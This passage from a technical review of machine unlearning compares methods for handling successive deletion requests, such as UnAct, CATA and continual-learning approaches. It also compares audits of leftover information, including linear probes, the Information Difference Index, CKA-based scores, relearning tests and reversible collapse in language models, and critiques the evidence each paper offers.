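$$\text{Energy Ratio}=\frac{(q\cdot u_t)^2}{\|u_t\|^2},\qquad \text{signed projection}=q\cdot u_t$$

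The Energy Ratio, the share of an update that lies along the common direction, fell towards zero where new requests stopped working. The signed projection shows whether an update moves forwards or backwards along that direction. It was close to zero for the requests whose data later returned, and it swung between large positive and negative values for the requests around them.

The Energy Ratio is weak evidence because $q$ comes from the same updates that the ratio then describes. Large updates have the most influence on $q$, so if the early updates are the largest, $q$ will mostly follow them and the later ones will seem to avoid it. Take four updates in a plane, at angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°:

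| Lengths of the four updates | Energy Ratios |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.93, 0.93, 0.50 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.52, 0.08 |

The directions are the same in both rows, so the steep fall in the second row comes entirely from the shrinking lengths. Shi and colleagues observed such shrinking in the same experiments.

A fairer test would estimate $q$ from one part of the sequence and apply it to another, or give every update the same length first. It would be more convincing to restore the missing movement along $q$, which should restore forgetting if too little movement along $q$ causes the failure. Shi and colleagues suggest using the Energy Ratio as a live warning of collapse, but a model's owner would have to calculate $q$ from past updates alone, whereas the experiments used the complete sequence.

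### A fixed limit on each edit

One way to limit damage is to fix the size of each edit in advance. *UnAct* (Abdul Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does this without gradients or retained data. On ResNet-18, the method measures how strongly each of the 512 channels in the last block responds to images of the class to be forgotten. It then shrinks the incoming and outgoing weights of a fixed percentage of channels, choosing those with the strongest responses. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, it repeats this for 20 rounds, measuring the responses again each time.

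The experiments compared UnAct with SSD on five successive deletion requests, each for one class, in five different orders. Both methods had been tuned for a single request and were not adjusted afterwards.

| Dataset | Method | All requested classes, after 2 requests | All requested classes, after 5 | Retained classes, after 1 request | Retained classes, after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSD | 47.7 | 76.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
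| | UnAct | 0.0 | 0.3 | 95.2 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-20 | SSD | 32.5 | 62.1 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| | UnAct | 0.0 | 1.2 | 85.1 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SSD | 0.0 | 0.5 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| | UnAct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 76.4 | 70.8 |

SSD's scores on CIFAR-10 are almost exactly what one would expect if only one requested class were forgotten at any time. If the network still recognised the other requested classes at the original rate of about 95%, its average accuracy would be 47.5% over two requested classes and 76% over five. The first class may have stayed forgotten while every later request failed, or each new request may have worked but revived the class before it. An owner would need the accuracy for each class, not just the pooled accuracy, to tell which happened.

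UnAct forgot every class but lost retained accuracy on the two datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-20, accuracy was stable for about three requests and then fell quickly, to 59.6% in the worst order. The fixed limit applies to each request separately. With these settings, a request can alter about a fifth of the channels, so five requests could alter nearly all of them. On CIFAR-100, the loss was steadier, at about 1.4 points per request. Abdul Muizz and colleagues point out that more classes share the same 512 channels there, so the selected channels are less specific to the class being forgotten. UnAct also changed 2.2% of the weights per request on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.2% for SSD.

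SSD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was stable in this experiment but eroded in Park and colleagues' experiment, which used the same dataset and architecture. Their requests covered three classes instead of one, and each team chose its own settings. SSD can evidently fail in different ways over a sequence of requests, so an owner cannot predict the type of failure just from knowing that the method is SSD.

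Processing deletion requests together did not avoid the problem. When Abdul Muizz and colleagues requested deletion of all five CIFAR-10 classes at once, with the same settings, accuracy on the deleted classes was still 84.3% with UnAct and 93.3% with SSD. Both methods might do better with settings chosen for a larger request.

### Going back to the original weights

Conflict-averse task arithmetic, or CATA, avoids editing weights that earlier requests have already changed. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, designed it for CLIP, a network that matches images with text. For each request, CATA works as follows:

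1. Fine-tune a copy of the original network on the images to be forgotten.
2. Reverse the resulting change in weights, keep only its largest entries and store them as that request's "task vector".
3. At each weight, add up the entries from all requests so far to find the dominant sign.
4. Average only the nonzero entries with that sign.
5. Add the combined vector, multiplied by 0.7, to the original weights.

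Suppose three requests have entries of −4, 3 and −1 at one weight. Their sum is negative, so CATA discards the 3 and averages the other two, giving −2.5. An ordinary average would be −0.67. The change at this weight is in the wrong direction for the second request, so its forgetting has to come from changes at other weights.

Lin and colleagues removed five ImageNet classes, one at a time, from a version of CLIP. After the fifth request, accuracy was 2% on the fifth class and zero on the other four, while retained accuracy had fallen from 59.4% to 54.3%. With ordinary averaging, retained accuracy was 57.8%, but accuracy on the first class had recovered to 16% and accuracy on the fifth was still 34%.

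They attribute the difference to conflicting signs, but ordinary averaging also weakens the effect of every request as the list grows. If only the first of five requests has an entry at some weight, ordinary averaging divides that entry by five, whereas CATA keeps it whole. Under ordinary averaging, retained accuracy rises from 55.8% after the first request to 57.8% after the fifth, which is consistent with the network gradually returning towards the original. A comparison that kept the overall strength constant would show how much the conflicts matter.

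CATA did less well on CIFAR-100. Over five requests, retained accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.4% on the same network and from 74.9% to 50.6% on a larger one. On the larger network, accuracy on the class "bed" was zero after the request to delete it, between 24% and 26% after each of the next three requests, and 4% after the last. Lin and colleagues measure re-emergence by comparing a class's accuracy just after its own request with its final accuracy, so by their measure "bed" changed by only four points.

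Starting from the original weights prevents edits from compounding, but it creates a privacy problem because the owner has to keep the original network, which still contains everything it learned from the deleted images. The stored task vectors also come from training on those images. CATA may be acceptable for suppressing unwanted concepts in a released model, but it does not remove the data's influence from the owner's files.

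FG-OrIU, a 2025 method designed for successive requests, uses orthogonality constraints on features and gradients. Shi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it relies on small adapters in vision transformers and does not transfer easily to VGG or ResNet. They therefore did not test whether it prevents plasticity collapse.

### Learning new data between deletions

Many deployed systems also go on learning between deletions. New training can repair retained abilities, but it also builds on weights that data from later deletion requests have shaped. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, analyse this case with the formal standard that compares distributions of networks. Their system learns a series of tasks, and a deletion request can remove any task it has learned so far. While learning a new task, it minimises

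$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The second term keeps the weights near their previous values and so protects earlier tasks.

Hu and colleagues split the extra error on the retained tasks into a part due to learning tasks in sequence and a part due to imperfect unlearning. A change that reduces one can increase the other. If $\mu$ is the lowest curvature of the loss and $L$ limits how steep the loss can be, the remaining influence of a task after $k$ further tasks is at most

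$$\frac{L}{\lambda}\,\rho^{k},\qquad \rho=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}$$

With $\mu=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $k=10$, the bound is about $0.001L$. With $\lambda=9$, it is about $0.039L$, or about 40 times as much, so stronger protection for old tasks makes old data fade more slowly. If $\mu$ is negative, as it can be for neural networks, $\rho$ is above 1 and the bound grows with time.

The simplest method relies on this natural fading and adds enough random noise to the released weights to hide what remains. It works best for data learned long ago. A more precise method stores the change in weights and an approximation of the curvature for each task, then uses them to estimate the effect of removing a task. Its error depends on the order of requests. If each request covers only tasks learned since the last deletion, the corrections do not interfere with each other. A request for an older task is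 harder because earlier corrections have already affected everything the system learned after that task.

The experiment split CIFAR-100 into 30 tasks and trained only a three-layer classifier, using features from a pretrained ResNet-18. Error is the distance from the retrained weights, measured before noise is added. The same deletion requests led to about twice as much final error in an unfavourable order as in a favourable one. The table gives results for the unfavourable order.

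| Method | Error | Time (s) | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 951 | 932 |
| Detailed curvature | 0.0087 | 269 | 5,679 |
| One curvature value per weight | 0.0094 | 284 | 1,130 |
| One value per weight, older records discarded | 0.0451 | 278 | 1,114 |
| Natural fading | 0.0835 | 261 | 974 |

Using one curvature value per weight is nearly as accurate as the detailed version and needs a fifth of the memory. After noise was added, both curvature methods kept test accuracy close to that of retraining. This is the only approach in this group with a formal guarantee over many requests. The guarantee holds only if the weights stay in a limited region, and the amount of noise depends on properties of the loss that the experimenters had to estimate. In the basic version, the guarantee covers only the released weights, because the internal copy that keeps learning may still contain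 information from deleted tasks. Hu and colleagues provide a stricter extension for that copy.

Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, divide the weights by role instead. They measure each weight's importance to the retained data and to the data to be forgotten, then treat four groups differently:

| Importance | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Mainly to retained data | Protect from forgetting steps and new tasks |
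| Mainly to deleted data | Reset and reuse for new tasks |
| Substantial to both | Apply ascent, without the part that opposes retention |
| Low to both | Leave free for new tasks |

After the edit, the network trains on a small retained sample to match its earlier outputs, with the deleted classes removed from them.

Deletions freed very little capacity for new learning, although in theory each one should free some, the reverse of plasticity collapse. By the end of each experiment, only 0.06% of the weights (about 7,000 of the 11 million in a ResNet-18) mattered mainly to deleted data. About 90% of the weights were unused and available anyway. Most of what the network had learned from the deleted data was in weights it also needed for the retained data.

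New learning also makes the results harder to interpret. In a test where the network chose among all the CIFAR-100 classes it had learned so far, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 52 points as the network learned later ones. A drop in accuracy on deleted data during such a sequence may therefore be ordinary catastrophic forgetting. To isolate the effect of a deletion request, an experiment has to compare the deleted data with data learned at the same time that nobody asked to delete.

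The method's clearest weakness was in handling subclass requests. After a CIFAR-100 subclass request, ResNet-18 still labelled 74.3% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 24.0% after retraining. Vahedifar and colleagues explain that a subclass depends on almost the same weights as the rest of its group, so the method can safely reset hardly any of them.

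## Tests for information left in the weights

A network can stop labelling any image as an airplane while its internal features still separate airplanes from everything else. Such a network can do well on every output-based test. Those results overstate how well the method handled the trade-off between forgetting and retained accuracy, because a method that removes almost nothing is unlikely to damage retained abilities.

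### Hiding a class in the last layer

In a ResNet-18, the encoder (everything before the last layer) turns an image into 512 features. The last layer, or head, has 512 weights for each class, and a class's score is the dot product of its weights with the features. Under neural collapse, each class's features cluster tightly around their mean, which points in the same direction as the class's weights. With $K$ classes and means of length 1, the dot product of any two different means is $-1/(K-1)$.

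On CIFAR-10, an airplane image would then score 1 for "airplane" and −0.11 for every other label. Reversing the sign of the 512 airplane weights changes the image's "airplane" score to −1, so another label wins. A truck image still scores 1 for "truck" and now scores 0.11 for "airplane". This edit hides the airplane class completely by changing 512 of about 11 million weights, and it leaves the features unchanged.

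Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, prove that gradient ascent on a class leads to nearly this arrangement if the features stay fixed. They also tested whether existing methods need to change anything besides the head. When NegGrad+ edited a whole ResNet-18 to forget one CIFAR-10 class, test accuracy was 0% on that class and 92.9% on the others. When it edited only the head, the figures were 0% and 93.1%.

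Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, built a deliberately superficial method to make the same point. The method trains only the head to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class masked. It took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, and its membership score was closer to the retrained model's than the scores of five established methods were.

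### What a new head can recover

A linear probe tests the encoder directly. Gao and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a new head on all the training data, including the forgotten classes, and measured accuracy on test images. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes. The UNSIR method trains on noise designed to disrupt a class and then repairs the network.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one class: output | CIFAR-10, one class: probe | CIFAR-100, one class: probe | CIFAR-100, ten classes: probe |
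|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Retrained | 0 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 73.6 | 67.6 |
| UNSIR with class-mean features | 12.9 | 31.2 | 35.2 | 21.0 |

The retrained model never trained on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, yet a new head using its features recognised 77% of that class. On the single CIFAR-100 class, its probe did better than the original model's. Features learned from other images are often useful for a new class, so a high probe score is evidence of leftover information only if it exceeds the retrained model's. SalUn's score exceeds it on CIFAR-10 and on ten CIFAR-100 classes, but no method's score does on the single CIFAR-100 class.

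The amount of data used to train the new head also affects the results. Jeon and colleagues used only 2% of CIFAR-10, about 100 images per class. The retrained model then recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class, while the models unlearned with SalUn and random relabelling recognised more than 82%. With so few examples, general features help less, and the test separates the networks more clearly.

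Gao and colleagues' remedy fixes each class's weights in the head to the average features of that class, so a method can't hide the class by reversing its weights and has to change the encoder. With UNSIR on CIFAR-10, this lowered probe accuracy from 85.3% to 31.2% and left accuracy on the other classes at 91.8%. For a privacy request, however, the result suggests over-forgetting in the features, because 31.2% is far below the retrained model's 77.4%.

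Their claim that the remedy consistently brings probe accuracy below the retrained model's is too strong. With SalUn and random relabelling on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy was still about 85%. Once these methods could no longer hide the class in the head, they barely forgot it, and the networks correctly labelled about 80% of the images from the class they were meant to forget.

### The Information Difference Index

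A probe of the last features may miss differences in earlier layers. Jeon and colleagues therefore estimate, at each layer, how much information the features $Z_\ell$ carry about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. They freeze the network up to that layer and train a fresh version of the later layers to tell forgotten images from retained ones. If $I_\ell$ is the resulting estimate of mutual information at layer $\ell$, the Information Difference Index (IDI) is

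$$\text{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\left(I_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}-I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\right)}{\sum_\ell\left(I_\ell^{\text{original}}-I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\right)}$$

An IDI of 1 means the unlearned network holds as much information as the original model, 0 means it holds as much as the retrained model, and a negative score means it holds less than the retrained model. If the totals were 3.0 for the original, 2.0 for the retrained and 2.7 for the unlearned network, the IDI would be 0.7.

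Jeon and colleagues' method, collapse-and-align (COLA), uses only the retained images. In the collapse phase, a contrastive loss pulls the features of each retained class into a tight cluster. Nothing holds the forgotten class's features together, so they fall into the retained clusters. The align phase then trains the whole network on the retain set with cross-entropy so the head fits the new features. The table compares COLA with other methods on one CIFAR-10 class with ResNet-18 and on five classes of ImageNet with the larger ResNet-50. EU-10 retrains some of the layers from scratch.

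| Method | CIFAR-10: IDI | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | ImageNet: IDI | ImageNet: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 95.6 | 0 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.67 | 95.1 | 0.10 | 76.2 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 95.4 | 0.34 | 75.5 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 95.4 | 0.52 | 76.5 |
| EU-10 | −0.35 | 93.6 | −0.05 | 65.8 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 95.4 | 0.04 | 76.2 |

All of these methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to less than 1%, except SalUn on ImageNet, so accuracy alone would hardly distinguish them. COLA took 4.9 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 155 minutes for retraining. The other methods' scores on one dataset are poor predictors of their scores on another. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB removed slightly more information than retraining did, but on ImageNet it left about half of the excess information, and fine-tuning did the reverse.

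An IDI of 0 does not guarantee complete removal, although Jeon and colleagues describe it that way. The formula adds signed differences, so too much information at one layer can cancel too little at another. The estimates also depend on how well the added layers train, and when they train poorly, information that is still there can appear to be missing.

### Comparing features in *POUR*

*POUR* uses a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two networks regard the same pairs of images as similar. Let $a_{ij}$ be the dot product of the first network's features for images $i$ and $j$, and $b_{ij}$ the same for the second network. Then

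$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}b_{ij}^2}}$$

Rotating or rescaling all the features does not affect CKA, which is useful because two training runs can learn equivalent features in different orientations. The Representation Unlearning Score (RUS) combines the CKA with the retrained model on the forgotten class, $C_F$, and on the retained classes, $C_R$:

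$$\text{RUS}=\frac{2C_FC_R}{C_F+C_R}$$

The unlearning method has two versions. POUR-P multiplies the final features by $I-ww^\top/\|w\|^2$, which removes their component along the forgotten class's weights $w$. Under neural collapse, this moves the remaining classes slightly further apart. With ten classes, for example, the cosine between any two remaining means changes from −0.11 to −0.125. But POUR-P leaves the encoder unchanged, much like an output filter. POUR-D trains the encoder to produce the projected features on the forgotten images.

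| Network | CIFAR-10: retained | CIFAR-10: forget | CIFAR-10: RUS | CIFAR-100: retained | CIFAR-100: forget | CIFAR-100: RUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5 | 95.0 | 0.42 | 77.7 | 92.0 | 0.68 |
| Retrained | 94.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 76.3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.0 | 0 | 0.76 | 76.3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 86.7 | 15.4 | 0.29 | 50.5 | 6.0 | 0.44 |
| POUR-P | 95.0 | 0 | Encoder unchanged | 77.7 | 0 | Encoder unchanged |
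| POUR-D | 92.9 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 73.4 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

POUR-P is nearly perfect if judged only by its classification scores. POUR-D has the best RUS among the methods that use only the forget set, but its RUS is barely higher than the original model's on CIFAR-10 and lower on CIFAR-100. The original and retrained encoders already represent the forgotten CIFAR-100 class fairly similarly (a CKA of 0.60), so most edits move the features away from both.

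### Recovering a class without any images

A probe trained on labelled images of the forgotten class may teach the class afresh. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) introduces an audit that trains without images. It draws random feature vectors and runs them through the unlearned network's head. The vectors that the head assigns most confidently to a retained class keep that label, and the least confident ones get the label of the forgotten class. The audit then trains only the head on these vectors and tests it on real images.

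The Relearning Score is the harmonic mean of the gain in forget accuracy and one minus any loss in retained accuracy, both as fractions. A test that labels everything as the forgotten class therefore gets a low score. Dehghani and colleagues subtract the score of a model retrained without the forgotten class, because general features allow some recovery. The table gives forget accuracy before and after the audit, averaged over ten classes, each removed separately from a ResNet-18. DELETE is the distillation method that nearly erased the other fish in an earlier experiment.

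| Network | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after | CIFAR-100: before | CIFAR-100: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 32.7 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 32.0 | 0.1 | 33.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 0 | 23.1 | 0.2 | 69.3 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 33.2 | 1.0 | 75.0 |
| SalUn | 8.4 | 80.9 | 0 | 35.7 |
| DELETE | 0 | 95.2 | 0 | 61.4 |

DELETE is more recoverable than the retrained model on both datasets. SalUn is much more recoverable on CIFAR-10 but less so on CIFAR-100, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ are more recoverable than the retrained model only on CIFAR-100. The audit lowers retained accuracy somewhat, including from 80.2% to 72.6% for the retrained model on CIFAR-100.

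Dehghani and colleagues summarise each method by its worst class, which makes small differences look larger. For example, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 has a maximum excess score of 0.18, although its average recovery is slightly below the retrained model's. An audit that fails to recover information is weak evidence that the information was removed. DELETE's Relearning Score was zero when it had to forget five CIFAR-100 classes at once, but 0.28 when it had to forget ten. Dehghani and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to the difficulty of deciding which random vectors should represent each forgotten class.

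### Relearning from retained images

The clearest evidence of leftover information about individual images comes from *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues. They made a ResNet-18 forget 500 CIFAR-10 airplane images that networks usually misclassify unless they have trained on them. Several methods left forget accuracy at about 50%, close to the retrained model's. They then fine-tuned every network on the retain set alone. Forget accuracy rose to nearly 100% for SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes the forgotten images' features away from their original values. The retrained model's forget accuracy stayed just below 50%.

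This test has a much better control than most probes. The extra training contained none of the forgotten images and did not help the retrained model recognise them, so general features cannot explain the recovery. The same pattern appeared when the 500 unusual images came from all classes, and in further tests on CIFAR-100 and with a larger ResNet.

The test reveals little about ordinary images. The retrained model already classifies typical or randomly chosen airplanes almost perfectly, which leaves little room for a suspicious rise in accuracy. The absence of a rise therefore does not prove that unlearning removed those images' influence.

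Siddiqui and colleagues link the recovery to how little the weights had moved. Networks that recovered easily were close to the original model. For SCRUB, accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the two sets of weights, whereas it fell sharply along the line between the original and retrained models. Further training on retained images may move a nearby network back towards the original. Training on test images instead led to somewhat less recovery, which suggests that the retained images help to reactivate what the network learned alongside them.

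The proposed remedies move the weights away from their original values. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Another method trains on the retain set while increasing the weights' distance from their original values. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third, which raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and unlearned weights, was less effective.

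The distance between the original and edited weights is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much information was removed. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can move them a long way without changing any output, so the size of an edit matters only if the edit disrupts what the weights compute.

### How long relearning takes

Another diagnostic measures how slowly a network relearns the forget set itself. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the excess error over $k$ steps of relearning:

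$$\text{Delay}=\sum_{t=0}^{k}\left(E_t-E^*\right)$$

$E_t$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps, and $E^*$ is the error of a network fully trained on that set. For convex losses and a suitable step size, the delay is provably at most the initial excess loss times the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

A long delay can come from a high starting loss rather than slow relearning. If the excess loss starts at 2 and shrinks by 10% per step, its sum over all steps approaches 20. The sum doubles to 40 if the excess loss starts at 4 instead, or if it shrinks by only 5% per step. A network that has collapsed can therefore score well. On Tiny-ImageNet, SalUn had a long delay after a request to forget a random 30% of the data, but its retained accuracy was only 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for retraining.

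Tran and Woo's method mixes a little fresh random noise into the weights at every step, while training on the retain set and, in some versions, applying weak ascent to the forget set. On the same request, the version with noise alone gave 50.8% forget and 54.0% test accuracy, close to the retrained model's 47.0% and 54.6%. It also had a long delay before relearning. But when they added noise to methods for removing nudity from an image generator, the models relearned nudity slightly faster than they did without noise. Tran and Woo suggest that the different training algorithm may explain the reversal.

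Maximising the delay is also a questionable goal for privacy. A retrained model may learn the deleted images quickly because it has seen similar ones, so if the unlearned model takes much longer, that could be a sign of damage.

### Reversible and irreversible collapse

Even a catastrophic collapse can be superficial. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied this in language models, not image classifiers. They call a collapse reversible if brief further training restores performance to near its original level, and irreversible if performance stays low. The table shows results for Yi-6B, a model with about six billion weights, after 100 successive unlearning requests. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the text to be forgotten and 65.5% on the retained text.

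| Method | Step size | Forget: unlearned | Forget: relearned | Retained: unlearned | Retained: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |

Gradient ascent made the model nearly useless at both step sizes, but the model was easy to repair after the smaller steps because the features in most layers still closely resembled the original's, as measured by CKA. The larger steps changed the deeper layers a great deal, and relearning did not restore them. Xu and colleagues argue that small changes near the output can ruin a model's answers, while changes spread over many layers build on each other and destroy the features.

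Irreversible collapse also destroys the abilities the model was meant to keep, so it is not successful unlearning. Xu and colleagues reserve "irreversible forgetting" for permanent loss confined to the forget set. Their test has no comparison model retrained without the forgotten text, and in some runs accuracy on the forget set ended higher than the original model's. At least some of that recovery could be new learning rather than the return of old information.

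### Whether deeper removal costs accuracy

Several results suggest that removing more information from the weights lowers accuracy on the retained data. In Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison, the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. Changing the encoder with POUR-D, instead of only projecting its features, lowered retained accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. EU-10 removed more information than retraining but lost two points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet. Tran and Woo's upper bound on the retained error also rises with stronger noise or ascent, although the error itself may not.

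COLA is the best evidence that a method can remove information from the encoder with little loss of accuracy. It almost matched the retrained model's IDI on both datasets, and its test accuracy was within 0.3 points of the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, the test accuracies of SalUn and SCRUB were within a tenth of a point of each other, although SalUn left nearly all of the excess information and SCRUB left none. The UNSIR result with class-mean features also shows a large change in the encoder with almost no loss of accuracy on the other classes.

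Removal need not lower accuracy much, since a model retrained without the deleted images contains nothing from them and usually performs well. The loss of accuracy seems to come from disrupting shared features without enough training to rebuild them, or from removing general features that a retrained model would keep. The two groups of results also differ in what had to be forgotten, which was whole classes for COLA and UNSIR, and unusual images from classes that remained in use for Siddiqui and colleagues' methods. SCRUB passed the IDI test on a CIFAR-10 class but failed the relearning test on unusual airplanes, so COLA's low IDI does not show that it would pass the relearning test.
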